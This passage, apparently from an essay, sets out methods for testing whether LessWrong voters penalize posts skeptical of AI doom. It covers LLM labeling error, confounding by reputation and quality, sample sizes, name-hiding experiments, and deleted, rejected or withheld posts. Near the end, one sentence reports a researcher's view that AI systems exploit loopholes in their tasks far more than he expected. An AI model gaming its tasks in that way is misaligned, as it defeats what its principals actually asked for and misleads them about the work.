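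Both tests used single statements or sentences, which are in some ways easier to code than a LessWrong post that concedes 19 points and disputes 27. Koçak and colleagues worked with long interviews, and two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. But the reviewers were checking whether the LLMs had extracted the arguments properly, and did not test the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic".

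A more basic problem is that the model may not receive the whole post. The EA Forum prototype sent GPT-5.5 at most 6,000 characters of each post. That limit would cut all of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky from his post and leave only agreements, so the model would probably label one of the best-known critiques of Yudkowsky's views as an endorsement of them.

An LLM may also recognize a famous post from its training data. It could then label a post by Christiano according to what other people have written about him, even with his name removed. The prototype increased this risk by including each author's name, even with an instruction not to let it affect the scores. A better approach is to remove the name, ask the model in a separate session to guess the author, and compare its labeling accuracy on posts it recognizes and posts it doesn't. Posts written after the model's training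 data ends provide another comparison, though the model may still recognize an author's style.

All of these checks need a random sample of posts coded by hand and kept separate from the posts used to refine the instructions. The important measures are sensitivity, the share of truly skeptical posts that the LLM labels skeptical, and specificity, the share of other posts that it labels not skeptical. If a fifth of posts are skeptical, a random sample of 300 will contain about 60 skeptical ones, and an observed sensitivity of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about ±0.1.

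Even highly accurate labels can lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 LLMs. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and checked whether the results matched those from human labels. Even with the best models they tried, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 5% for detecting humor, but over 65% for some models when classifying ideology or the framing of an issue, tasks closer to coding stance on AI doom. Errors were most common, at nearly 70%, when a result was near the usual threshold for statistical significance.

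Current models are much stronger than those available in 2025, so these rates are probably lower now. But another problem that Baumann and colleagues found will probably remain. By choosing among the models and a handful of rewordings of the instructions, they could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect. They recommend that researchers commit in advance to a model and a set of instructions, and report every combination they try. This seems especially important on LessWrong, where many people who might run the study already have a view about the answer.

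### How coding errors change the gap

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts are truly skeptical and average 20 points, while the other 800 average 30. The true gap is 10 points. An LLM with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 codes them like this:

| | Truly skeptical | Truly not skeptical | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled skeptical | 160 | 80 | 23.3 |
| Labeled not skeptical | 40 | 720 | 29.5 |

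The gap appears to be only about 6 points because a third of the posts labeled skeptical aren't skeptical, and their higher scores raise the group's average. Labeling errors like these always shrink the gap if they are unrelated to scores, so a study that finds a small penalty may be underestimating it.

If the errors *are* related to scores, they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose that skeptical and other posts both average 30, but the LLM mislabels 80 muddled posts, which average 10, as skeptical. The posts labeled skeptical would then average 23.3 and the others 32.1, a gap of almost 9 points, even though no voter had penalized skeptics. This could plausibly happen on LessWrong, since confused or angry posts are both hard to code and unpopular.

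A method called design-based supervised learning can correct both kinds of error. People code a random sample of the posts, and the researcher uses the mistakes in the sample to adjust the LLM's results for the whole set. If people code 200 of the 1,000 posts, each mistake they find stands for five. In the example with the true gap of 10 points, a typical sample would contain 16 posts wrongly labeled skeptical and 8 skeptical posts that the LLM missed. The correction goes as follows:

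- Number of skeptical posts: 240 − (5 × 16) + (5 × 8) = 200
- Their total points: 5,600 − (5 × 16 × 30) + (5 × 8 × 20) = 4,000
- Their average score: 4,000 / 200 = 20

Subtracting these from the totals for all 1,000 posts gives an average of 30 for the rest, which restores the gap of 10. The same steps would remove the false gap in the other example, because the adjustment uses the actual scores of the miscoded posts. The method depends on the human labels being right, which is another reason kappa matters.

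The correction also makes the estimate noisier. Suppose one of the 8 missed posts scored 300 instead of 20. The true gap would be 8.6 points, but the correction would put it at only 1.6 because it counts that post five times. Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods, including this one, brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. The false positive rate was around 10% with just 100 human labels and no LLM labels, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and LLM labels without a correction.

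People could do all the coding for LessWrong posts. At ten minutes a post, the 901 posts on AI risk collected for *From paperclips to bombs* would take each of two coders about 150 hours, which is manageable for a funded project. An LLM would be more useful for the comments in the same dataset, which are far more numerous.

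## How can quality and author reputation be separated from stance?

Imagine that LessWrong readers ignore stance completely. Posts by newcomers average 5 points and posts by established authors average 50, whichever side they take. But newcomers write 80% of the skeptical posts and only 40% of the others:

| | By newcomers | By established authors | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical posts | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 |
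| Other posts | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 50 = 32 |

The raw gap is 18 points, although nobody has penalized a skeptic. Comparing newcomers only with newcomers, and established authors only with established authors, would eliminate it. This comparison is harder on the real site because reputation comes in degrees, quality is difficult to measure, and some factors a researcher would want to hold constant result from earlier votes.

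### A fuller regression

Adding author, topic and month to the earlier regression of score on stance and quality gives:

transformed score = b·S + c·Q + d·(S × Q) + author + topic + month + chance variation

S still marks skeptical posts, but Q is now a quality rating on a ten-point scale minus the average rating, so a post of average quality has a Q of 0. The coefficient b is the effect of skepticism on a post of average quality, c is the effect of each extra point of quality, and d is how much the effect of skepticism changes with each extra point.

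The author term is a separate number for each author. It accounts for whatever raises or lowers the scores of all that person's posts, such as a following, a large automatic self-vote or a pleasant style. The topic term accounts for LessWrong readers favoring some subjects, as the crosspost comparison found, and the month term accounts for changes in average scores over time.

Scores need to be transformed so that a few very high-scoring posts don't dominate the result. The usual choice is a logarithm, which turns equal percentage differences into equal distances, but zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) tested Reddit scores on a log scale and had to drop every score of zero or below. On LessWrong, that would exclude many of the posts that the complaints are about. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion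 *LW anchoring experiment maybe* suggested taking the logarithm of the score's absolute value and then restoring the minus sign. This method still fails at zero, and it treats scores of 1 and −1 as equal.

The inverse hyperbolic sine, asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1)), is defined for every score and behaves like a logarithm for large ones. But it stretches small scores, so a rise from 0 to 5 counts about as much as a rise from 5 to 50. A researcher should therefore check that ranking the posts gives a similar answer.

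If only weak contrarian posts suffer, d should be positive. For example, if b is −0.22 and d is 0.11 on a log scale, a skeptical post of average quality loses about 20% of its score, one rated two points below average loses about 36%, and one rated two points above average loses nothing. But a positive d isn't enough to show that only weak posts suffer. With the same d and a b of −0.66, even the post rated two points above average would lose 36%. The researcher should therefore report the effect of skepticism at several levels of quality, each with its margin of error.

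The choice of scale can create or remove this pattern. Suppose weak and strong consensus posts average 10 and 40 points, while weak and strong skeptical posts average 5 and 20. The skeptical posts score 20 points lower when strong and 5 points lower when weak, but 50% lower in both cases. Anyone testing the claim should therefore pick the scale before seeing the data. If skeptical posts score lower than consensus posts when weak but higher when strong, the pattern will usually appear on either scale.

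The test also needs a lot of data. With equal numbers of posts in all four combinations of stance and quality, the margin of error for the interaction is twice the margin for the average effect of stance, so measuring it equally well takes four times as many posts. Strong skeptical posts are probably the scarcest of the four, which would increase the number of posts needed even further.

### How much do author and timing matter?

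Most of the relevant evidence comes from Reddit, where votes also determine what people see. In *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock*, Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2017) studied six communities that share captioned pictures. They paired posts that appeared in the same community at nearly the same time, on average 15 seconds apart in the two largest communities, and tried to predict which post in each pair would become more popular, where random guessing would be right half the time.

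| Community | Correct using the author's record | Correct using picture and caption |
|---|---|---|
| aww (cute animals) | 56.3% | 67.1% |
| pics | 55.3% | 62.7% |
| cats | 54.6% | 65.9% |
| MakeupAddiction | 60.9% | 67.7% |
| FoodPorn | 56.0% | 65.8% |
| RedditLaqueristas (painted nails) | 68.4% | 66.4% |

Content was a better predictor than the author's record in every community except the nail-painting one. The nail-painting community was the smallest of the six, with about 27,000 users, and its regulars presumably recognize one another. LessWrong is probably more like that community than like aww, which had about a million users.

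Even there, the result doesn't prove that voters favor familiar names. The most useful part of an author's record was how often earlier posts and comments had done well, and people with good records may have learned what the community likes. Hessel and colleagues say they can't separate status from experience.

Pairing posts submitted seconds apart removed a large effect of timing. On the subreddit aww, posts submitted at 6 a.m. averaged about 64 points and those submitted at 7 a.m. about 93, but within the pairs, a model given only the posting times did no better than guessing. LessWrong has far too few posts for 15-second pairs, but posts from the same few days could be paired. Pairing also removes the need to transform scores, because only which post in each pair scored higher matters.

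Reputation looks even weaker in comment threads. *Talking to the crowd* (Jaech, Zayats and colleagues, 2015) measured it by counting how many of a user's past comments had reached a certain score, so that one very popular comment couldn't inflate it. In a science forum, the participant with the best reputation wrote the top comment in 9.3% of threads. In five other communities, the figure was between 0.3% and 3.9%. These numbers are low partly because threads contain many comments. The science threads averaged about nine, so a randomly chosen comment would be the top one about 11% of the time.

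Jaech and colleagues had more success with timing and position in the thread. A model using only these picked the highest-scoring of ten consecutive comments 22% to 31% of the time, compared with 15% to 19% by chance. Adding the text and the author's reputation improved the predictions in four communities and worsened them in two.

Early votes can change the final score too. Glenski and Weninger wrote a program that randomly gave each of 93,019 new Reddit posts one upvote, one downvote or no vote. Four days later, excluding the program's own votes, the upvoted posts scored 11.02% higher on average than the posts given no vote, and the downvoted posts scored 5.15% lower. In a similar trial on comments, a downvote cut the final score by 37.4% on average, while an upvote didn't reliably raise it. In an earlier experiment, which Gwern quotes, early upvotes led to more upvotes and raised final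 ratings by 25%, but users corrected early downvotes.

On LessWrong, established authors' posts start with higher scores because their self-votes carry more weight. If a higher starting score attracts more votes, as early upvotes did on Reddit, subtracting the self-vote from the final score won't remove all of the advantage. A few early readers who dislike a skeptical post could likewise lower its final score by more than the weight of their own votes.

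### Comparing authors with themselves

A regression with a term for each author estimates the effect of stance by comparing each author's skeptical posts with their other posts. A well-known writer might average 30 points on skeptical posts and 40 on the rest, while an obscure one averages 6 and 16. The gap is 10 points for both, so their difference in fame doesn't affect the estimate.

If posts are compared only with others by the same author, people whose posts all take the same stance add nothing to the estimate of the stance effect. Hessel and colleagues considered pairing posts by the same author on Reddit but decided against it, because at least 75% of the posts in the pics subreddit came from people who had deleted their accounts or posted only once.

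Authors who have written both warnings about AI doom and skeptical posts are unusual. Readers may respond more favorably to a skeptical post from someone who has published several warnings, because they already trust that person to know the arguments. An estimate based on these authors would then be weak evidence of how readers treat someone who has always been a skeptic.

Comparing posts by the same author also misses any penalty readers apply to everything that author writes. If readers come to see someone as a skeptic and take 10 points off all his posts, including those about sleep, the estimated penalty is zero because his skeptical posts lose no more than his others.

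A mixed model is a common compromise. It treats authors' usual scores as draws from a shared distribution, so authors with only one post still contribute to the estimate. But in its basic form it also assumes that an author's general popularity is unrelated to stance. That assumption is false in the opening example, where most skeptical posts come from newcomers, so the researcher would have to add newcomer status to the model separately.

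### Controls that hide bias

A researcher who wants to keep the one-time authors could adjust for each author's karma instead, but karma partly reflects how readers voted on the same views in the past.

A regression that holds karma constant can miss part of the penalty for skepticism, because earlier penalties may have lowered the skeptic's karma. Suppose two people write equally well, but one holds the common view and has 1,200 karma, while the other is a skeptic and has 800. The whole difference comes from readers marking down the skeptic's earlier posts for their stance. On the next post, readers take off another 10 points for skepticism, and every 100 karma adds one point through followers and a heavier self-vote. The skeptic's post finishes 14 points behind, but the regression would capture only the 10 points lost to its own stance and leave out the 4 that come from old penalties.

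Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The stance penalty in the strict sense is the 10 points the author would gain by changing the stance of that one post. The 14 points are closer to what an author loses by being a known skeptic.

The distortion can be much worse if the researcher has no good measure of quality. Suppose a skeptic and a believer have posted equally often and both have 1,000 karma, but only the skeptic's posts are penalized. The skeptic has probably written better posts. If that extra quality adds 10 points per post and the penalty subtracts 10, the two will score the same, and a comparison of authors with equal karma will show no bias.

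Votes may also affect how much people write. *Good Question!* (2026), a study of random upvotes on questions, describes a separate experiment by Jiang (2025) on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It reports that Jiang found active users who received random upvotes on their answers went on to post 15% more answers. If LessWrong authors respond similarly, a stance penalty lowers a skeptic's karma both by taking points off existing posts and by discouraging new ones.

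Karma that an author earned before first writing about AI is a safer control, and account age is safer still because votes don't affect it. Frontpage status and comment count are poor controls because both are determined after publication. For example, if moderators kept skeptical posts off the front page more often than other posts, adjusting for frontpage status would hide the karma those posts lost as a result.

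### Who should judge quality?

Quality ratings can hide bias in the same way. If LessWrong users supply them, the ratings may already contain the penalty the study is looking for, and an LLM tuned to match karma would copy it. Brooks and Botas, whose EA Forum project graded posts with LLMs, asked readers how acceptable they found tuning graders on karma. One commenter suspected that the grades reflected tone or complicated language, which would also correlate with karma. Another noticed that a post of news and job listings got a particularly high grade for "epistemic quality".

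Even an untuned LLM's judgments of quality may reflect the community's tastes. Philosophy Bear's *I've solved content discovery conditions* compared AI rankings of 57 contest essays with rankings by readers of Scott Alexander's blog, many of whom presumably also know LessWrong. The average ranking by two of Anthropic's models correlated at 0.76 with the readers' ranking. That could be because both rankings track the quality of the writing, or because the models picked up the community's tastes from the large amount of its writing online.

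Agreement with specialists was lower in a pilot described in *Grant Proposal*, a plan to benchmark AI evaluations of research. GPT-5.2 Pro and human experts rated 55 papers, and their ratings correlated at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on what they rated. Newer models may do better.

Noise in quality ratings can make a regression show a stance penalty where none exists, even if the ratings are unbiased. Suppose skeptical posts are one point worse on a ten-point quality scale, each point of quality is worth 6 karma, and readers don't care about stance. The raw gap is 6 karma. If half of the variation in ratings among posts of the same stance is noise, the regression will estimate that each rated point is worth only 3 karma. It will attribute 3 karma of the gap to quality and wrongly attribute the other 3 to stance. Averaging ratings from several raters per post reduces this error.

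On the EA Forum, Kyriacos (2023) wondered in *Do Anglo EAs care less about the opinions of Non-Anglo EAs?* whether users called "Steve" and "Jane" got more engagement than "Ahmed" and "Fatima". In the discussion, a user named NickLaing suggested that a team of people could rate posts without seeing the authors' names, then compare the karma of posts with similar ratings. The same method could be used on LessWrong, but raters would still see each post's stance, so their own views could affect their ratings.

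Raters from outside the community, such as philosophy graduate students or science editors, have less of a stake in the answer, but they may not know that an argument is ten years old and has a standard rebuttal. They may also miss things that regular readers dislike. In the same discussion, titotal complained that the EA Forum is too harsh on small grammatical errors and on posts that lack its dispassionate tone and jargon. If skeptics on LessWrong more often write like outsiders, they could lose points for style, and a study with outside raters would count this as a penalty for stance. A separate rating of how closely each post follows the site's usual style would help.

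Another option is to recruit raters from both camps and report their ratings separately. In this invented case, the raw gap is 12 points and each point of quality is worth 6 karma:

| Raters | Consensus posts | Skeptical posts | Gap explained by quality | Stance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI doom | 7 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Doubt AI doom | 5.5 | 6.5 | −6 | 18 |
| Average of both | 6.25 | 5.75 | 3 | 9 |

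The average of the two camps' ratings isn't necessarily correct, since one camp may be better at judging arguments. But if skeptical posts still show a penalty when people who expect doom rate their quality, defenders of the site will find it hard to dismiss. The charge of bias will be hard to sustain if no penalty appears even when skeptics do the rating.

A researcher using crossposts wouldn't need quality ratings. They could code each post's stance and use its EA Forum karma as a stand-in for quality, as *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get* did, but this method would miss any penalty that the two sites share. Crossposts are probably most useful as a check on blind ratings, because the two methods have different sources of error.

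### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Even a careful study will leave something unmeasured, and critics will say that the missing factor explains the result. A standard formula for the bias from an omitted variable turns that objection into numbers:

bias = (points the factor adds to a score) × (how much more common it is among other posts than among skeptical ones)

Both quantities are what remains after adjusting for everything already in the regression. If a study finds a stance penalty of 10 points, a hidden factor could explain all of it in any of these ways:

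| Points the factor adds | Difference in how common it must be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 percentage points |
| 15 | 67 percentage points |
| 25 | 40 percentage points |
| 45 | 22 percentage points |

A critic might say that skeptical posts score lower because they answer the standard rebuttals less often. If 70% of other posts and 40% of skeptical posts answer them, and doing so adds 15 points to a post's score, this difference would explain 4.5 points of the 10-point gap. Explaining the rest would require another factor or a larger effect.

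Researchers can gauge how strong a hidden factor would have to be by comparing it with one they have measured. In the opening example, having an established author added 45 points to a post and was 40 percentage points more common among the other posts, which produced a gap of 18 points. A hidden factor would have to be about 56% as strong as that to produce a gap of 10. The researchers can then ask a critic to name a factor that strong.

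The margin of error also matters. If the estimated penalty is 10 points but could plausibly be from 2 to 18, a hidden factor worth 2 points is enough to make the data compatible with no penalty. Hidden factors can also make a real penalty look smaller than it is. This could happen if the skeptics who keep posting on LessWrong are unusually good writers and the ratings don't fully capture this.

### Changing only the conclusion

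In an experiment, readers are randomly shown one version of a text or another, so hidden differences even out over many texts. Gwern's study of first comments accidentally included a small experiment like this. In 2012, after certain LessWrong articles were posted, a second account posted either praise or criticism, depending on a coin toss. Both kinds of comment gave stock reasons, such as "thorough citation of claims" or "too many studies cited".

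Gwern compared critical and complimentary comments on 17 articles. The critical comments averaged about −6.4 points and the complimentary ones about −0.3, and the true difference was probably between 2 and 10 points. Gwern had not expected a difference, because the two kinds of comment were much the same apart from a negation. Gwern concluded that LessWrong users are hostile to poorly thought-out criticism but not to fluffy praise.

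This is decent evidence of a double standard for empty comments, though not necessarily one based on stance. People may find it ruder to announce a downvote than an upvote, and the comments criticized individual articles, not the case for AI doom.

Full posts about AI doom are harder to match, because reversing the conclusion of a good argument usually leaves a bad one. A researcher could instead write about evidence that points both ways and prepare two endings, one in which the author's estimate of doom falls from 20% to 5% and one in which it rises from 5% to 20%. Blind raters would confirm that both endings follow equally well from the evidence, and the researcher would toss a coin to choose which version to publish. Readers would notice the same text posted twice on one site, so the experiment needs many different texts.

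It would be cheaper and more honest to show volunteers one version in a survey and ask how they would vote. But people who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual, and a survey doesn't measure the effect of seeing other people's votes.

### Changing or hiding the name

NickLaing also suggested a test in which the same people would write similar posts under randomly assigned pseudonyms. He worried that this would be a bit disingenuous, since the forum's users would be experimented on without their consent.

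Another EA Forum user came close to proposing such a test for views on AI. The user asked a more popular author to imagine arguing from a pseudonymous account that human-level AI is very unlikely to arrive soon, and predicted that the author would earn much less karma per post for the same effort and care. This would change both the author's reputation and stance, so either could explain a drop in karma. To separate the two effects, a test would need skeptical and alarmed posts under both known and unknown names.

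An informal trial on Stack Overflow had a similar problem. Jon Skeet, one of the site's best-known contributors, spent several months answering questions as "Daisy Shipton" to see how people would treat a new user with a traditionally female name (*Farewell Daisy Shipton*, 2018). The account earned about 12,000 reputation points. But it differed from Skeet's own account in both apparent gender and standing, and a commenter pointed out that he needed a second new account with a male name for comparison.

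His disguise was also weak. Daisy wrote about Skeet's usual subjects, and his own account became inactive when hers appeared, although only one person wrote to ask whether they were the same. Skeet never published full results. He later said he had drafted an article, but that readers could too easily see whatever they wanted in it. He reported only that he had encountered no blatant sexism. Anyone who tries this on LessWrong should publish the plan first, including which results would count against bias.

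A site can test the effect of reputation by hiding names from some readers. *Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that did this for 89 weeks on a site similar to Reddit, with more than 6,400 viewers and nearly 350,000 comments. The experiment randomly varied whether a viewer saw the name of a comment's author. In *New Working Paper*, apparently about the same experiment, Taylor (2014) wrote that 5% of each comment's viewers could not see the name. Showing names helped commenters with good reputations and hurt those with poor ones.

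The most quoted result is easy to misread. MIT Sloan (2022) announced that the presence or absence of names explained over half of the variance in people's votes, with a figure of up to 61%. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, show where that figure comes from. The model estimates how strongly a commenter's reputation predicts votes when names are hidden, and how much stronger the link becomes when they are visible:

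| | Link with names hidden | Addition when names are visible | Share due to names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | 0.424 | 0.163 | 28% |
| Downvotes | −0.129 | −0.199 | 61% |

Therefore, 61% of the link between reputation and downvotes depends on seeing the commenter's name. The whole model, including a term for every viewer and every commenter, explains only about 4% of the variation in downvotes.

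When Chand and colleagues reran the analysis, they found a range of 26% to 60% for votes alone, close to the original 28% to 61%. Their full reported range of 15% to 60% also includes replies, where the estimate fell from 25% to 15%. Replacing the separate author and viewer terms with a mixed model hardly changed the estimates.

Reputation still predicted upvotes fairly well when names were hidden, presumably because commenters with good reputations wrote better comments. Reputation is therefore partly a measure of quality, not just an unfair advantage. Showing names affected downvotes more than upvotes. If LessWrong works the same way, a well-known skeptic may get far fewer downvotes than an unknown one for an equally good post.

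LessWrong has a setting that hides authors' names and karma. In *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status*, a user reasoned that if posts got similar numbers of upvotes whether or not names were shown, readers must be judging each post independently. The user wasn't sure that judging by the author is bad, since a name helps readers quickly guess whether they will enjoy a post.

People who choose to hide author names may be fairer than most, so a sound test would hide names from a random share of readers. If skeptical posts trail by 10 points among readers who see names and by 4 points among those who don't, then names account for 6 points of the gap. The remaining 4 could come from either stance or quality. The site would also have to hide early scores, because a new post that starts at 10 points plainly has an established author.

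Keeping authors anonymous is difficult. A member of the LessWrong team who had considered an official option for anonymous posting noted that readers could identify who wrote an anonymous comment by voting on it and checking whose karma changed.

### How many posts would it take?

For an experiment with two equal groups of posts, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

posts per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

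The scores of the 17 articles in Gwern's experiment have a standard deviation of about 0.72 on a natural log scale. If a post's stance lowered its score by 20%, the effect would be about 0.22 on that scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size (z = 0.84) with a 5% false positive rate (z = 1.96), a study would need about 165 posts in each group, or 330 in all.

LessWrong had 536 posts in November 2025, excluding those by Inkhaven residents. An experiment with 330 planted posts would flood the site if it ran for a month, and would be conspicuous even over a year. At ten hours a post, writing them would take 3,300 hours. An LLM could write them much faster, but then the votes might reflect how readers feel about AI writing. Detecting a penalty that halved scores would take only 17 posts in each group.

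The real requirement is probably higher than 165 posts per group, because all 17 articles scored at least 9 points, and scores for newcomers' posts, some of them negative, surely vary more. With a standard deviation of 1.2, detecting a 20% penalty would take about 450 posts per group. Quality ratings that explained 30% of the variation in scores would reduce the original requirement from 165 to about 115.

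Deception on this scale would also be hard to justify. Gwern thought the deception in the comment experiment was no big deal, because the authors had volunteered and the coin toss meant they wouldn't lose karma on average. But the readers had not volunteered, and hundreds of insincere posts would waste much more of their time than 17 short comments did.

A more acceptable plan would use sincere posts by real skeptics and believers and randomize only the names on them. The LessWrong team could announce that some posts over the next few months would carry temporary pseudonyms. Readers might become more suspicious of unfamiliar names, but this would affect posts on both sides. Since the writers would choose their own conclusions, the study would still need blind ratings to separate stance from quality.

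Hiding names from randomly chosen readers takes the least work of these experiments, because it needs no planted posts and every reader who sees a post adds an observation. Taylor and colleagues had over 12 million observations from a few thousand viewers. Only the LessWrong team could run this experiment, because outsiders can't control what each reader sees.

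## Which posts and authors never reach the data?

A scrape of LessWrong contains only posts that somebody wrote, moderators let through and the author left up. If skeptics lose more of their posts at these stages than other people do, the remaining scores can give a false picture of how readers treat skeptics.

Suppose skeptics write 100 drafts about AI and other authors write another 100. In each group, half the drafts would score 15 points if readers ignored stance, and half would score 45. Readers take 10 points off every skeptical post. Skeptics can guess a draft's score, and they don't publish anything they expect to score under 10.

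| | Weak drafts | Strong drafts | Average of published posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 50 withheld (would have scored 5) | 50 published at 35 | 35 |
| Others | 50 published at 15 | 50 published at 45 | 30 |

Skeptical posts appear to do 5 points better than the rest, although readers penalized every one of them. With accurate ratings of quality, a researcher could see the penalty on strong posts, where skeptical ones score 35 and others score 45. But the data would contain no weak skeptical posts, so nobody could test the claim that voters penalize those most.

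Missing posts can also exaggerate a penalty. Suppose instead that skeptics publish all their weak drafts on LessWrong but take 40 of their 50 strong ones to personal blogs, where they have their own readers. Their 60 remaining posts average 10 points against 30 for everyone else, and this 20-point gap is twice the real penalty.

### Drafts and deleted posts

People rarely say that they have decided not to post, but some did in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a 2019 discussion of why so few AI safety researchers write on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. One participant avoided quick comments because friends excuse mistakes in conversation, while mistakes in writing would reflect badly on the writer. Another thought readers expected posts to be as good as those by the site's most celebrated essayists, rather than to sound like informal research talk. Neither reason depends on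 the writer's views on AI doom, but someone who expects a hostile audience probably spends longer on each draft and abandons more of them.

Deleted posts cause a different problem, because authors can see a post's score before deciding whether to delete it. Suppose skeptical posts and other posts are equally good, and each would score 5, 15 or 25 depending on luck. Other authors' posts average 15. A 10-point penalty lowers the skeptics' scores to −5, 5 and 15. If skeptics delete the posts with negative scores, their remaining posts average 10, and the penalty looks like 5 points. If they delete everything under 10, their remaining posts average 15, and the penalty disappears from the data. Quality ratings can't correct for this, since the posts were equally good.

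An outsider could catch most of these deletions by downloading new posts every hour and noting which ones disappear. A single download made years later would miss them. For example, it would not include the essay on contrarian writing that fell to −17 before recovering to −3 if its author had deleted it on the second day.

Moderators also occasionally remove posts. They have said that in most cases they can "unlist" a post instead of deleting it, so anyone with a link can still read it. A dataset built from the site's ordinary lists would presumably miss unlisted posts too.

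### First posts that moderators reject

Moderators read every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. In spring 2023 they began to reject some of these and list the rejections on a public page, usually with a reason, according to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*. Before that, they often approved poor submissions, sometimes downvoting them, and left readers to judge them.

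In any study that spans the change, many of the worst posts by newcomers drop out of the data in 2023, so newcomers' average scores should rise even if nobody votes differently. If newcomers write a large share of the skeptical posts, a raw gap in scores between skeptics and others would also shrink.

Some of the standard reasons for rejection could lead moderators to reject skeptics' posts more often. Moderators turn away introductory material about AI, posts that ignore earlier discussions much of the audience knows, and posts that don't respond to basic arguments about their topic. In a 2023 discussion of the new rules, one participant welcomed challenges to the site's basic assumptions, but gave two examples of arguments against AI doom that newcomers shouldn't make without reading the rebuttals. One was that general intelligence can't exist because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which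 say that no learning method beats all others on every possible problem. The other was that people could simply unplug a dangerous computer. Another participant found "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and saw the danger of groupthink, but thought that a lot of criticism was poorly thought out or repeated debates that had already taken a lot of time.

Moderators are also hard on newcomers who worry about AI. One moderator's draft list of common mistakes in AI posts includes the proposal to build an AI that does nothing, which the moderator compared to a very expensive rock. A user who browsed the rejections soon after the page opened found only one kind that sounds skeptical, friendly reminders that current AI isn't superintelligent yet. The others were a video message to Yudkowsky, long and mediocre stories about AI, and beginners' questions.

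In recent years, most rejections have probably had nothing to do with the user's view of AI doom. In spring 2023 the team was rejecting about nine comments and a few posts a day. In *Raemon's Shortform*, in a comment apparently from mid-2025, Raemon wrote that the team had about 30 new users to process each morning. He thought it turned away more than half of them, probably over three-quarters, for submitting LLM "slop". If it turned away three-quarters, it would reject more than 600 first submissions a month, some of them comments. By one user's count, LessWrong accepted 507 posts in February 2026.

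Many of the rejected writers believed they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot. Eight months later, Raemon saw fewer submissions from such writers and more that looked at first glance like real machine learning experiments. The team disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

The standard that moderators enforce also depends on how many new people are arriving, as the moderator Ruby wrote in *LW moderation* (2023). A first post that they would have approved in a quiet year might fail in a busy one, so a fair comparison needs to match skeptical first posts with other first posts from the same few weeks.

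LessWrong's rules on LLM writing also keep some posts out. First-time writers may not include any AI-written text. In March 2026, LessWrong announced stricter enforcement for established users. They must put text that an LLM wrote or substantially revised in a labeled section, and software rejects posts that score above a threshold on an LLM detector. Light editing and help with research remain acceptable. The team said it had enforced the earlier rules mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

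Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, worried that the new rule covered four of his own popular posts. He said that if it had applied when he wrote them, he would have broken it or published on a personal blog. Moderators answered that the detector would have passed all four. The rule could distort a comparison between skeptics and other writers, even though it isn't about AI doom, if skeptics use LLMs more or less than the others do, or if more of them are newcomers, who face the stricter version.

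In *Issue with AI alignment*, a complaint on the EA Forum, a writer whom LessWrong had turned away asks how many other users the site rejected similarly. The writer thought a newcomer should have counted as "diversity" and wanted feedback that a personal blog wouldn't provide. The rejections are public, so a researcher could begin to answer the question. Two coders could set aside the LLM output, label the stance of each remaining rejected post about AI, and compare those stances with the stances of first posts that moderators accepted in the same month. Rejected posts have no scores, so blind raters would have to judge whether the skeptical ones were worse.

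### Authors who write less

Rate-limited authors can still post, but less often, so an average across posts gives the least popular authors the least weight. For example, one well-liked skeptic might write ten posts that average 40 points, while another would write ten that average zero but is limited to two. The twelve published posts would average 33 points, while all twenty would have averaged 20. Averaging each author's scores first, and then averaging across authors, gives 20 again. However, this method leaves out authors who have published nothing, and it gives an author with one post as much weight as an author with fifty.

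Some people stop posting by choice. A participant in Nathan Young's 2025 thread claimed that excellent critics of AI pessimism had cut back, and a few researchers have explained why they did or nearly did. They seldom give low scores as the main reason.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, is the clearest case. In 2022 he published an influential argument that training an AI with rewards need not make it care about reward, which went against the way many people on LessWrong talked about the danger of AI. In a 2023 feedback thread, he wrote that he mostly felt bad about the site and slightly dreaded logging on. He complained of groupthink, though he thought it had improved over the previous year or two. He hesitated to post the complaint because he might lose goodwill with the moderators.

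Turner mainly objected to how people argued. He wrote that few of them would bet on existential risk or give numerical predictions, and that many of the field's standard ideas made no testable predictions until AI was already taking off. He thought that if he refuted one argument, people would find another for the same belief. "Why bother?" he asked. "It feels like nothing I say will matter."

Habryka offered to look for bets that he and Turner could both accept, but said he expected AI to look great until it suddenly went wrong, so they would make much the same predictions in the short term. Turner thought their predictions already differed. Another user told Turner that newer and quieter readers were listening and changing their minds. If so, his writing had more influence than the replies showed, but he still found the arguments tiring.

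Turner writes on his LessWrong profile that he doesn't use the site much anymore, and he directs visitors to his own website. He still appears in the data, though, because he was commenting in late summer 2026, when he admitted that AI systems exploit loopholes in their tasks far more than he had expected. His profile also lists an op-ed urging people to listen to warnings about AI. A scrape of his recent contributions might therefore make him look as if he had always been worried, and it would miss any criticism of the field that he had published only on his own site.

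Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gave an earlier account in the *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* discussion. He wrote that most of the audience shared assumptions about AI safety that he did not hold. For want of a better label, he called these "the MIRI viewpoint". When asked whether he saw this in votes, in what people posted or in who replied, he said all three.

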